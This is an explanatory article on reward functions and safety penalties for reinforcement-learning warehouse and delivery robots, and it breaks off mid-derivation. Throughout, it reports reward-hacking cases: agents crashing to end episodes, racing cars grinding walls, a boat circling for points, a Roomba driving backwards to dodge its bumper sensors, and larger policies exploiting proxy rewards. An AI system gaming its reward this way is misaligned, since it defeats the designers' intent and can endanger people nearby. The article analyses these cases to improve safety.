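# Reward design and safety constraints for warehouse and delivery robots trained with reinforcement learning

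## How warehouse and delivery robots learn from rewards

Warehouse and delivery robots carry, sort, stack or deliver goods with little direct human control. Engineers can write the rules that steer them by hand, and often still do. In reinforcement learning, software instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour over many attempts to increase the total. The formula for the reward determines what the robot learns to do well. If the formula counts only speed, the robot receives no penalty for hitting people or objects.

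### The machines

Amazon, which operates more than a million robots, started in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose wheeled machines bring whole shelving units to workers so that nobody has to walk the aisles, according to Infobae. Hercules, a later shelf carrier, can carry up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kg), according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Another Amazon robot, Proteus, drives in open areas among employees. Sorting floors use robots closely related to the shelf carrier. Each one collects one package from a workstation and ejects it from an onboard conveyor belt at the chute for its destination, according to Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025).

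Robot arms pick and stack items. Amazon's Robin lifts single packages out of jumbled piles with eight suction cups, and its newer Vulcan has force sensors that give it something like a sense of touch. AmbiStack, from Ambi Robotics, hangs from a gantry and loads pallets with whatever boxes come down the conveyor. Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, moves totes, the plastic bins warehouses use to store and carry small items.

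Outdoors, the robots move faster and share space with the public. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that the Coco 2 delivery robot travels at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and in bike lanes, well above its speed on the pavement. The largest delivery robots are road vehicles. Uber Eats works with Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, in Mountain View and Houston, according to The Robot Report.

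### One tote, one trip

Suppose a wheeled robot has to take a tote from a rack to a packing station forty metres away. Ten times a second, its computer takes in the *state*, which includes the robot's position, its speed and any obstacles between it and the station. It then picks an *action*, here a speed and a steering angle. The rule that turns state into action is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. After each action, the *reward function* produces a number, the *reward*. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write state, action, policy and reward as s, a, π and r.

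The robot never has direct access to the state, only to camera images, wheel counts and laser distances. A person standing behind a rack, for example, is part of the state but may not appear in any of the observations. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the policy over a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states that would fit the robot's past observations and actions.

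One trip from rack to station is an *episode*. The designer has to define which events cause its *termination*, such as the tote arriving, a time limit running out, or perhaps the robot hitting something. If a crash ends the episode, the total reward excludes whatever the robot would have earned or lost afterwards.

That total is the *return*, and training tries to make it as large as possible on average:

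$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here T is the last step of the episode and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. If γ is 1, rewards are not discounted. Suppose the reward function then gives 10 points for a delivered tote and subtracts 0.1 for every second of the trip. A 40-second trip has a return of 6, and a 30-second trip has a return of 7. Training will push the robot towards the 30-second trip whether or not it clips a cart on the way, because this reward function has no penalty for collisions.

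The discount factor, γ, determines how much future consequences count. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a crash thirty seconds from now carries about 5 per cent of the weight of the same crash now, since 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05. If γ is 0.999, it carries about 74 per cent. This small change in γ can therefore determine whether a danger at the far end of the aisle affects how the robot sets off.

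A sensible γ depends on how long an action goes on having effects. Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, trained a policy at Amazon to slow down or speed up the labelling machines that feed a warehouse's conveyors. They give the example of one decision every fifteen minutes and γ = 0.6, which puts nearly 90 per cent of an action's total weight into the first hour. Their results also show how far reward and return can come apart. The best of their three algorithms scored 114 per cent worse than the existing control on immediate reward and 23 per cent better on estimated long-run value. (Both are estimates from historical logs. Nobody ran the policy on live conveyors.)

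To get from these numbers to a better policy, many methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return that will follow a given action in a given state. Write that prediction as Q(s, a). After each step the software compares it with

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′ and next action a′, and nudges Q towards y. At first the critic knows nothing about the 10 points at the packing station. After some successful trips, its prediction rises for the last metre before the station, then for the metre before that, and eventually the value of arriving has spread back to the rack. The policy shifts towards whichever actions the critic rates higher. A penalty for a crash would spread backwards in the same way, through the moves that led up to it. But the critic has to have data on crashes first,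 and somebody or something has to supply them.

### Why training happens in simulation

A half-trained policy could injure people if it learned by trial and error around them while moving half a tonne of shelving. Simulation removes this danger and is much faster. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe, and can replay the same situation exactly. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports that Digit's balance and movement controller, a small network with fewer than a million parameters, trained for decades of simulated time in three or four days. Coco Robotics uses simulated streets, pedestrians and vehicles to train its software on awkward cases before a robot leaves the depot.

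Learning on real machines is possible but slow. Google's *Robotic deep RL at scale* (2023) describes 23 robots that sorted waste in the company's office buildings over two years, and even that project used simulation to get started. Logs from past operation are another source of experience, and Li and colleagues used only logs. Because logs contain only what the old controller did, a critic can greatly overestimate the value of untried actions. Conservative Q-Learning, the algorithm that did best in their comparison, lowers the predicted value of any action the data do not support.

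*Simulation-to-reality transfer* means getting a policy trained in a simulator, which only approximates the real world, to work on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues describe in detail how simulators differ from reality. Real friction changes with speed and surface, joints flex, and materials deform on contact, while simulators mostly assume rigid bodies and simple contact. When the battery voltage sags, motors deliver less torque than they did in simulation. Real sensor noise depends on lighting, motion and surface, but many simulators add the same random error everywhere.

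Motors and other mechanical parts also lag, but most simulators treat an action as taking effect at once, as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) points out. At Coco 2's top speed, a hypothetical unmodelled delay of a tenth of a second would mean nearly 60 centimetres of travel before the brakes began to act.

Two further differences between simulation and reality affect safety. First, simulated people are simple agents with set motion patterns and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about them. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot can learn to drive straight at them, because doing so never causes a collision in simulation. Second, a simulator records every contact exactly, which makes a collision penalty easy to compute. A real robot may have no sensor that detects a light brush against a sleeve, in which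 case the reward used in training can't be recomputed on the robot.

Aljalbout and colleagues measure the damage with a *performance gap*,

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where J is the expected return of the same policy π in simulation and in reality. It is a reasonable measure with one awkward property for this subject: it is only as good as the reward inside it. If the reward counts delivery time alone, a robot that delivers equally fast in both worlds has a gap of zero, however many more people it startles in the real one.

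To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, engineers measure the real machine's friction, mass and delays and copy them into the simulator, or train an extra network to correct the simulator's errors. To handle the remaining differences, they vary such quantities from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy can't depend on any single value. Then they test on hardware, adjust the simulator and retrain. The simulator should also include emergency behaviour. Real robots often have virtual walls, or a routine that brings them to a gradual stop when communication fails, and a policy that has never trained with these may react badly when they activate. Training in simulation can work very well. Agility reports that Digit's controller went from simulation to the physical robot with no further training.

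### Motion, handling and scheduling

"The robot uses reinforcement learning" can mean several quite different things, because the learning may sit at any of three layers of control.

The *motion* layer turns a target position into wheel speeds or joint movements. To train Digit, Agility draws random target positions, orientations and speeds for the hands and torso from the whole space the robot can reach, and the reward depends on the distance and angle between the hand and its target. Most earlier work on legged robots rewarded them for matching a velocity instead. That signal is more forgiving, but the robot drifts out of position unless a planner or a human operator keeps correcting it.

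*Handling* covers how a machine grasps, places or stacks an object. Ambi Robotics trains AmbiStack in simulation and rewards the policy for filling the space densely, but only if the stack stays stable to the end. The simulator therefore has to model the friction between boxes and how much weight each box can bear before it is crushed. An error in the crushing model would let the policy score well in training with stacks that crush the bottom boxes in real use.

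Software at the *scheduling* layer decides which robot goes first or which station gets which job, but doesn't control the robots' motors. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes one such system, which the university developed with the automation firm Symbotic. A learned policy sets the priorities among robots, and a conventional planning algorithm then works out the routes. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, trained a policy to choose which half-empty totes should go to human stations and which to robotic ones. The policy's state consists of measures such as queue lengths, tote counts and fill levels. It doesn't include injuries to people, so another part of the system has to prevent them.

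### Which deployed robots are known to use it

Robots trained with reinforcement learning have entered everyday settings since 2023, when Google wrote that they were absent from them. Little has been published about these robots since then, and most of it comes from their makers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 survey, provides a useful scale for grading such work, from Level 0 for methods tested only in simulation to Level 5 for methods that run on a commercial product.

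AmbiStack has the clearest claim to Level 5. Ambi Robotics says that reinforcement learning in simulation optimises the machine's pallets and that the machine is in commercial use. Digit is the best candidate at the motion layer. Agility Robotics says in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that the skills it deploys at customer sites draw on reinforcement learning, traditional control and human demonstrations. Digit moved those totes at GXO, a logistics firm that NVIDIA lists as a customer in its account of the simulation-trained controller. Agility does not say in the announcement how much of the tote work depended on a learned policy and how much on ordinary programming.

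It is harder to determine how much delivery robots rely on reinforcement learning. Coco Robotics says that it pretrains its autopilot models on video and then fine-tunes them by reinforcement learning in simulation, but that is not enough to determine how much of the driving on a given street comes from the fine-tuned model. Nuro's engineers published a paper on reinforcement learning, *Enabling Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Booher, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and Nuro followed in July 2024 with a post on combining the method with imitation of human driving. These publications show that Nuro has worked on the method, but they are weak evidence about what its vehicles run today.

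The public evidence on scheduling comes only from simulations and logs. The MIT and Symbotic system raised throughput by about 25 per cent in simulated warehouses, and MIT says it is far from real deployment. Sengupta and colleagues also evaluated their policy in simulation. Amazon's traffic software is in use, but *DeepFleet* describes models that learn from records to predict robot movements, with reinforcement learning only as a possible later step. AWS says Proteus uses "foundation models" and Vulcan uses "machine learning", but either term could describe a system trained with or without rewards. Companies have little reason to publish their training methods, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that they aren't using reinforcement learning.

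### Harms that are rare in the data

The worst thing a warehouse or delivery robot can do is hit a person. It can also hit equipment, such as a rack, a cart or another robot, or damage goods by dropping, crushing or tipping them. A *near miss* is an event without contact in which the distance or the *time to collision* falls below a stated threshold. Time to collision is the number of seconds until contact if both parties keep the same speed and direction. For example, if a robot moving at 2 metres per second and a person walking at 1 metre per second are heading straight towards each other from six metres apart, the time to collision is two seconds.

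Most of these events are rare in a working fleet. NVIDIA reports that Serve Robotics' pavement robots have made over 100,000 deliveries with a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, which implies about 200 failures per 100,000 trips from all causes. The rate doesn't measure safety, since a robot can bump someone and still complete its delivery. The failures are also often unusual. Fortune (2025) reports a talk in which Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun said that trouble often starts when the robots leave simulation for city pavements. She gave a baby goat as an example of the "long tail" of odd events.

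Even rare collisions can noticeably reduce a warehouse's output, whether or not anyone is hurt. According to MIT, a collision or a traffic jam may force a firm to shut a whole warehouse for hours while people sort it out. Suppose a floor completes 5,000 trips an hour and a collision stops it for two hours, losing 10,000 trips. A driving habit that causes one such collision per million trips would reduce throughput by 1 per cent. One of the MIT researchers says that even 2 or 3 per cent has a huge impact in this industry. An injury does far more harm than lost trips, and most of that harm falls on somebody other than the operator.

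Trial-and-error learning copes badly with rare but heavily penalised collisions. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it has many collisions to learn from. But once a policy averages, say, one collision in 10,000 trips, a batch of 1,000 practice trips has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. In a batch without collisions, the penalty doesn't enter the calculation, however large it is, while the seconds saved by cutting a corner count on every trip.

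## What robots learn when only speed is rewarded

A speed-only reward is based on progress, velocity or time saved, with no penalty for harm. A collision therefore changes the return only by adding or saving time. A robot trained on this reward will learn to avoid collisions that slow it down, ignore those that don't affect its time, and seek out the few that save time.

### Harm that counts as zero

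Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, they expect it to knock the vase over. This happens even though the learning algorithm is working correctly, because the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot learns to take the quickest path.

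In symbols, suppose a reward function subtracts c points per second. Some contact lengthens the trip by Δt seconds (a negative number if it saves time) and does an amount of harm h. The contact changes the return by

$$\Delta G = -c\,\Delta t + 0 \cdot h$$

The tote robot described earlier loses 0.1 points per second. If it saves two seconds by shoving a cart aside, it gains 0.2 points, whether the cart is carrying cardboard or glass. Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

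Under this formula, the robot learns to avoid objects and people according to how much they slow it down, which has little to do with how easily they break or get hurt. Driving into a steel rack stops it dead, so Δt is large and the return falls. A policy trained this way can therefore look quite careful in a test hall full of heavy obstacles. Driving into an empty tote or a loose stack of cartons, or at a person who jumps back, adds almost no time.

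A robot can have a near miss without losing any time. Suppose it can pass a worker at five centimetres, or take one more second and pass at a metre. The wider path loses 0.1 points on every such trip and earns nothing in return, so training will tend to remove it. The robot could go a simulated year without touching anyone and still have learned to pass everyone as closely as possible.

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract points for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues argue that a real room contains many other such things, including walls and electrical sockets, and that listing them all may not be feasible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds the examples of scratching furniture and bumping into people, and tests the problem in a small simulation. An agent on a grid earns reward for reaching a goal, but a box stands in the way. The agent can take a short route that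 pushes the box where it can't be retrieved, or a longer one that keeps the box movable. The designers want it to take the longer route, but they reward it only for reaching the goal.

One way to avoid the list would be to penalise every change the robot makes to its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the penalty measures how far the room has moved from its starting state, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. That would be unworkable in a warehouse, where stock moves all day. The paper also considers comparing the room with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. Designers then have to define "nothing", and suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box may not be passive. The paper suggests using a safe but mediocre policy as the baseline. For a warehouse, that might be the hand-written controller that the learned policy would replace.

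### Crashing to stop the clock

If a crash ends the episode, a robot can score higher by crashing than by completing its delivery. Suppose it loses 1 point per second and earns 50 points for reaching a goal 100 seconds away. A perfect trip scores 50 − 100 = −50, but hitting the nearest rack after 5 seconds scores −5. Training maximises the total score, so it favours the crash.

Early training favours this behaviour. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it gets the −5 in its first few attempts. It may not get the −50 for a long while, and when it does, that result is worse than the −5.

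Several changes would repair the example, though a penalty that is merely large-looking may not:

| Rule | Arrives after 100 s | Crashes after 5 s | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ends the episode, no penalty | −50 | −5 | Crash |
| Crash ends the episode, penalty of 40 | −50 | −45 | Crash |
| Crash ends the episode, penalty of 60 | −50 | −65 | Arrival |
| No penalty, arrival bonus of 100 instead of 50 | 0 | −5 | Arrival |
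| No penalty, but the crashed robot keeps losing points until a 200-second limit | −50 | −200 | Arrival |

With a cost of c per second, a trip of T seconds, an arrival bonus B and a crash at time t, the collision penalty P has to satisfy

$$P > c\,(T - t) - B$$

In the example this gives 100 − 5 − 50 = 45. The requirement grows with the length of the trip. A penalty of 60 is enough when the goal is 100 seconds away. At 150 seconds, arriving scores −100 and crashing scores −65, so a robot with this reward could learn to deliver to the near stations and crash on the way to the far ones. (This is only the penalty that makes a certain crash worse than a certain arrival. Knox and colleagues' 2021 audit of driving rewards asks the harder question of how much collision risk a reward will tolerate.)

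If a robot is rewarded for progress instead of penalised for time, ending the episode after a crash discourages crashing. A robot that earns 1 point per metre, for example, loses all the points it could have earned later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes how much a simulated walking robot can depend on such a rule. The usual version of the task ends the attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height, partly to save computing time. When Batra and colleagues removed this rule during a search for varied ways of walking, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

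The hidden penalty is an odd safety measure because it shrinks as the robot nears its destination. On a forty-metre trip at 1 point per metre, a crash after 5 metres forfeits 35 points and a crash after 39 metres forfeits one. Unless there is also an arrival bonus, the robot loses the least by crashing near the end of its route, which in a warehouse may be a packing station where someone is standing.

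### Racing cars that ground along the wall

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the omitted-outcome problem while training a policy to drive in a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics. Their aim was the lowest possible lap time, with no other cars to race against. But a lap takes more than a minute, and one number at the end gives little hint of which of several hundred actions were good. So they rewarded progress instead. At each step the software projects the car's position onto the centre line of the track and pays for the distance gained since the last step:

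$$r^{\text{prog}}_t = cp_t - cp_{t-1}$$

where cp is the car's progress along the centre line. With this reward alone, the cars didn't brake for sharp bends. They ground along the walls.

Fuchs and colleagues connect this to the discount factor. They set it to 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for another. The cars made ten decisions a second during training, so progress ten seconds ahead counted for only 13 to 16 per cent as much as immediate progress. Braking loses distance immediately, and the car makes it up on the following straight, when the gain is heavily discounted.

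Later work on the same series of games gives a different explanation. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Imamura, Seno and colleagues, 2021) penalises wall contact so that the policy doesn't learn to save time by hitting a wall. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) penalises it because a car could use walls to change direction quickly. The difference matters for robots because a γ closer to 1 should reduce wall-grinding if discounting is the cause, but if hitting the wall is faster, better training will only make the policy more skilled at it.

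The obvious repair is a fixed deduction for touching a wall. Fuchs and colleagues tried several sizes, and the car either didn't react or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. They replaced the fixed deduction with one that depends on speed:

$$r_t = r^{\text{prog}}_t - \begin{cases} c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 & \text{while touching a wall} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

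Here v is the car's velocity and the weight c_w is 0.0005. Because the speed is squared, the deduction is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. The stated reason for this choice is that a car loses acceleration when it hits a wall.

The squared penalty may also work better because it gives the robot a reason to slow down during contact. Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second and scrapes along four metres of racking. The contact lasts 40 steps at 1 metre per second and 20 steps at 2 metres per second. With a fixed deduction of 0.1 per step, the slow robot loses 4 points and the fast one loses 2, which favours faster scraping. If the deduction is 0.1 times the speed squared, the slow robot still loses 4 points but the fast one loses 8. A policy can then improve gradually, by touching the rack more slowly and eventually not at all.

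With the squared penalty, the policy beat every human time in the comparison. In one of three settings, it lapped in 1:15.913, compared with 1:16.062 for the fastest of 52,303 players. Beating that player's time took 56 to 73 hours of training and an average of about 946,000 kilometres of simulated driving.

But the penalty applies only to contact, and the policy learned to use the whole width of the track, leaving very little room between the car and the walls. An expert player invited by Fuchs and colleagues said he could technically drive the same line but would touch the wall in 999 out of 1,000 attempts. The game's own rule-based driver keeps a safety margin from the walls, which is part of why it was eleven seconds slower per lap in the same setting. Dharna and colleagues notice a similar pattern in board-game and poker programs, where training raised average scores by using up the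 margin that human experts keep for bad outcomes.

A policy trained only for speed can leave so little margin that small errors cause collisions. When Fuchs and colleagues delayed a trained racing policy's decisions by 20 milliseconds, its lap times hardly changed. At 100 milliseconds, the car braked too late for the sharpest bend and hit the wall. At 150 milliseconds, it often hit the edge of the track and lost more than six seconds a lap. When the tyres had less grip than in training, it touched the outer edge in the three sharpest bends. The researchers think retraining with the delay might be enough to reduce the loss it causes. But most simulators leave out mechanical lag, so a delivery robot with margins this thin could pass every simulated test and then hit something outdoors.

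By 2024 the reward had more terms. Vasco and colleagues, whose policy drives from camera images in Gran Turismo 7, subtract points for wall contact, for having at least three tyres outside the track limits, and for large or inconsistent steering changes. The off-track penalty is meant to stop the car cutting corners, which breaks the racing rules and which a reward for centre-line progress does not discourage. The off-track and wall penalties both multiply time by speed, so they measure the distance covered off the track or against the wall. The scraping robot would therefore lose the same number of points at either speed.

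In this game, at least, the policy reached super-human speed even with several penalties in its reward. It beat the best human time in 94 per cent of its laps at Monza, 99.8 per cent in Tokyo and all of them at Spa. However, the designers still added the penalties one at a time, each for a shortcut that somebody had thought of or seen.

### Average speed is not travel time

A designer who cares only about speed still has to decide how to measure it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learned policy set the acceleration of the rest, using only their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The goal was to keep commutes short and driving smooth. In one version of the training reward, the researchers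 replaced commute time with average velocity, which sounds like much the same thing. They call such a substitute a *proxy reward* and the measure the designer wants the *true reward*.

Policies with small networks merged their cars, and traffic on the main road slowed slightly to let them in. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. To see why, suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges and every car slows to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 28.5, so stopping scores better even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. In the simulation, average velocity and average commute time both rose.

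Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments covering traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, and three of the four were traffic rewards. One of these traffic rewards measured velocity only near the merge. A warehouse could make a similar mistake by timing its robots only in the main aisles. The other four flawed rewards did not lead to worse results on the true reward, including one that gave too little weight to smooth acceleration in traffic.

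A flawed reward doesn't always produce bad behaviour. One of the researchers sorted the trained policies by their true reward, leaving out the unclear cases, and classed as problematic 7 of 23 policies rewarded for average velocity and 9 of 16 rewarded for velocity near the merge. A firm that tested its reward on a small network and then trained a larger one for deployment could have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also let the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps in the traffic simulation. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell.

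Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues predicted something like this in *Specification gaming* (2020). The term, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on an objective as written while missing its purpose. They argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would never reach, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

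Judging by these experiments, picking a proxy that usually rises and falls with the true reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even in some cases where the two had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was negative in only one case, average velocity in the merging task.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had already checked. Given one problematic and one acceptable policy from the average-velocity task, two of the three detectors ranked the problematic one as more suspicious only 53 and 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The third did so 71 per cent of the time.

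The true reward in the merging experiment covers only delay and acceleration, so the experiment is not direct evidence about collisions. It is more relevant to the targets that a fleet operator might set. As in that experiment, one robot waiting forever at a junction could let all the others drive faster, raising average robot speed while making time per order worse.

### Harm that the sensor or simulator misses

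OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent that crashed while pursuing points rather than speed. The agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward getting ahead. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as badly designed reward shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning towards the real goal. The fires and crashes evidently did not reduce the agent's score enough to outweigh the points it gained by circling.

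Rewards for speed have loopholes too. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to create fast-moving creatures and produced very tall ones that got their speed by falling over. The algorithm bred and selected designs instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

A collision penalty doesn't discourage collisions that the robot can't detect. The usual example is a story about a Roomba, a household vacuum robot. Its owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hits on its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back.

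The story can be traced to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that Victoria Krakovna compiled from several earlier lists. The entry is a few sentences in the first person, with no measurements, code or training details, so it is only an anecdote. It is plausible, though, because the penalty was for bumper signals, which were no longer a good measure of collisions when the robot drove in reverse. A warehouse robot with contact strips only along its front edge would have the same loophole.

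Errors in a simulator can hide harm in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting. It scored very well, but it relied on errors in the imitation, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will usually fail in the actual game. If simulated pedestrians always step aside in the same way, a delivery robot could learn to exploit that, however large its collision penalty.

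None of these cases happened in a working warehouse. Gran Turismo, CoastRunners and Doom are games, the merging cars and the hip-sliding humanoid exist only in simulators, and the Roomba was a hobby project. *AI Finds A Way* gathers 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers, and many of these accounts also come from games and simulators. Dharna and colleagues say such episodes mostly circulate as informal stories and are seldom formally published.

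A robotics firm may also catch such a problem early, so that the flawed policy never reaches a warehouse. Fuchs and colleagues did this when they saw their cars driving against the wall and changed the reward. Pavement delivery robots have crashed in public, but a crash alone doesn't show what reward was used to train the robot, or whether one was used at all.

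## The terms of a reward that includes safety

All existing work on training simulated crowds has two reward terms in common, according to *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022): a positive one for reaching the goal and a negative one for collisions. Designers add others to encourage particular behaviour, or because arrivals and collisions alone give an untrained robot too little to learn from. A fairly typical reward for the tote robot, driving among people, would add up six terms at every step:

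| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival bonus | $+B$, once, at the goal | Makes delivery worth the trip |
| Progress | $w_p\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$ | Gives feedback long before arrival |
| Time cost | $-c\,\Delta t$ | Discourages waiting and detours |
| Collision penalty | $-P$ on contact | Makes contact worse than delay |
| Near-miss penalty | $-k\,(D - g_t)$ while $g_t < D$ | Keeps a margin around people |
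| Smoothness penalty | $-w_s\,\lvert\omega_t\rvert$ | Discourages sudden swerves |

Here d is the distance to the goal, Δt the length of a step in seconds, g the gap between the robot and the nearest person, D the gap below which the near-miss penalty starts, and ω the robot's turning speed. The other letters are weights that the designer picks.

*CrowdMove* (2018) gives 15 points for arriving and 2.5 for each metre of progress, and deducts 15 for a collision and a small amount for fast turning. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) also gives 2.5 points per metre, with 20 for arriving and 10 for reaching a waypoint on the way. On the tote robot's forty-metre trip, the progress term would total 100 points, far more than the arrival bonus it is meant to support.

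Progress should also be measured along the route rather than in a straight line, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) recommend in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. If a rack stands between the robot and the packing station, the straight-line distance shrinks as the robot drives up to the rack and grows again while it goes round. The review covers driving research, where many rewards count only distance travelled or speed, so a car can increase its reward while heading away from its destination.

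A time penalty can apply from the first step or only after the robot exceeds a time limit, a mechanism that the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) calls vital. Smoothness terms usually penalise turning, hard acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Two of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed penalised hard braking, even though it is sometimes the only way to avoid hitting someone.

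A reward can also include a term that has almost no effect. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled service robot with a nine-term reward that gives 50 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. Because of how they scale the other terms, the robot loses only 0.00016 points a second for turning at its top rate. The time-efficiency term gives the earliest possible arrival less than 0.002 points more than the latest. Neither term can have had much influence on what the robot learned.

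### How hard the robot hits

The simplest collision penalty subtracts the same number for every contact. Abouelazm and colleagues cite a dozen driving papers that use it, and they criticise it for ignoring severity. The table compares it with three alternatives, with weights that make each of them subtract 10 points for an impact at 2 metres per second (v is the robot's speed at contact):

| Penalty | Formula | Touch at 0.2 m/s | Impact at 2 m/s |
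|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Scaled to impact speed | 5v | 1 | 10 |
| Scaled to kinetic energy | 2.5v² | 0.1 | 10 |
| Speed squared plus a constant | 2.22(v² + 0.5) | 1.2 | 10 |

A flat penalty of 10 points per collision is the same for a touch at 0.2 meters per second as for an impact at 2 meters per second, although for a 100-kilogram robot the touch carries 2 joules of kinetic energy and the impact 200. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a rack and the robot can no longer stop in time. Braking would soften the impact, but the robot would lose 10 points either way, so the penalty gives it no incentive to brake.

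The energy version, which resembles the Gran Turismo wall penalty, has the opposite weakness. The tote robot loses 0.1 points for a touch at 0.2 metres per second, the same as for taking one second longer. If contact doesn't end the episode, a robot stuck behind a slow worker for more than a second would score better by nudging the worker out of the way. The last row, a form that Abouelazm and colleagues take from one of the reviewed papers, adds a constant to discourage this. The penalty for a nudge then equals that for 12 seconds of waiting, so a robot stuck for 15 seconds would still score better by nudging.

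A penalty based only on speed also leaves out mass, so a loaded shelf carrier would receive no higher penalty than an empty one at the same speed. And if v is the robot's own speed, a robot that stops suddenly in front of someone receives only a very small penalty when that person walks into it.

The severity of a collision also depends on what the robot hits. For each type of person or object, the reward in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) has a separate collision penalty and a separate distance at which the robot counts as uncomfortably close. Some driving rewards base the penalty on the damage itself. A simulator can calculate the damage, but Abouelazm and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to calculate in real traffic.

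### When close is not the same as dangerous

A collision penalty gives feedback only after the robot has hit something, while a near-miss penalty also covers the far more common trips where it only came close. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes the usual reward in crowd navigation: 1 point for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a small penalty for a gap under 20 centimetres. But the same paper counts any approach within 50 centimetres as discomfort when it evaluates robots, so a robot that passed everybody at 30 centimetres would receive no penalty in training and fail the comfort test every time.

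Distance alone can be a very poor measure of danger. If a robot drives beside a worker at the worker's own speed, 15 centimetres away, it receives the distance penalty at every step, even though the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. Now suppose the robot is five metres from a worker and driving straight at them at 2 metres per second, while they walk towards it at 1.5. They would collide in 1.4 seconds at those speeds, but the distance penalty stays at zero until the last 20 centimetres, which take less than 0.06 seconds. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could hit the worker without receiving the near-miss penalty.

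To calculate time to collision, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Imminent Collision for Multi-robot Navigation*, treat both parties as circles that keep their present velocities. If Δp is their relative position, Δv their relative velocity and R the sum of their radii, contact happens at the time τ when

$$\lVert \Delta\mathbf{p} + \tau\,\Delta\mathbf{v} \rVert = R$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose earlier solution is

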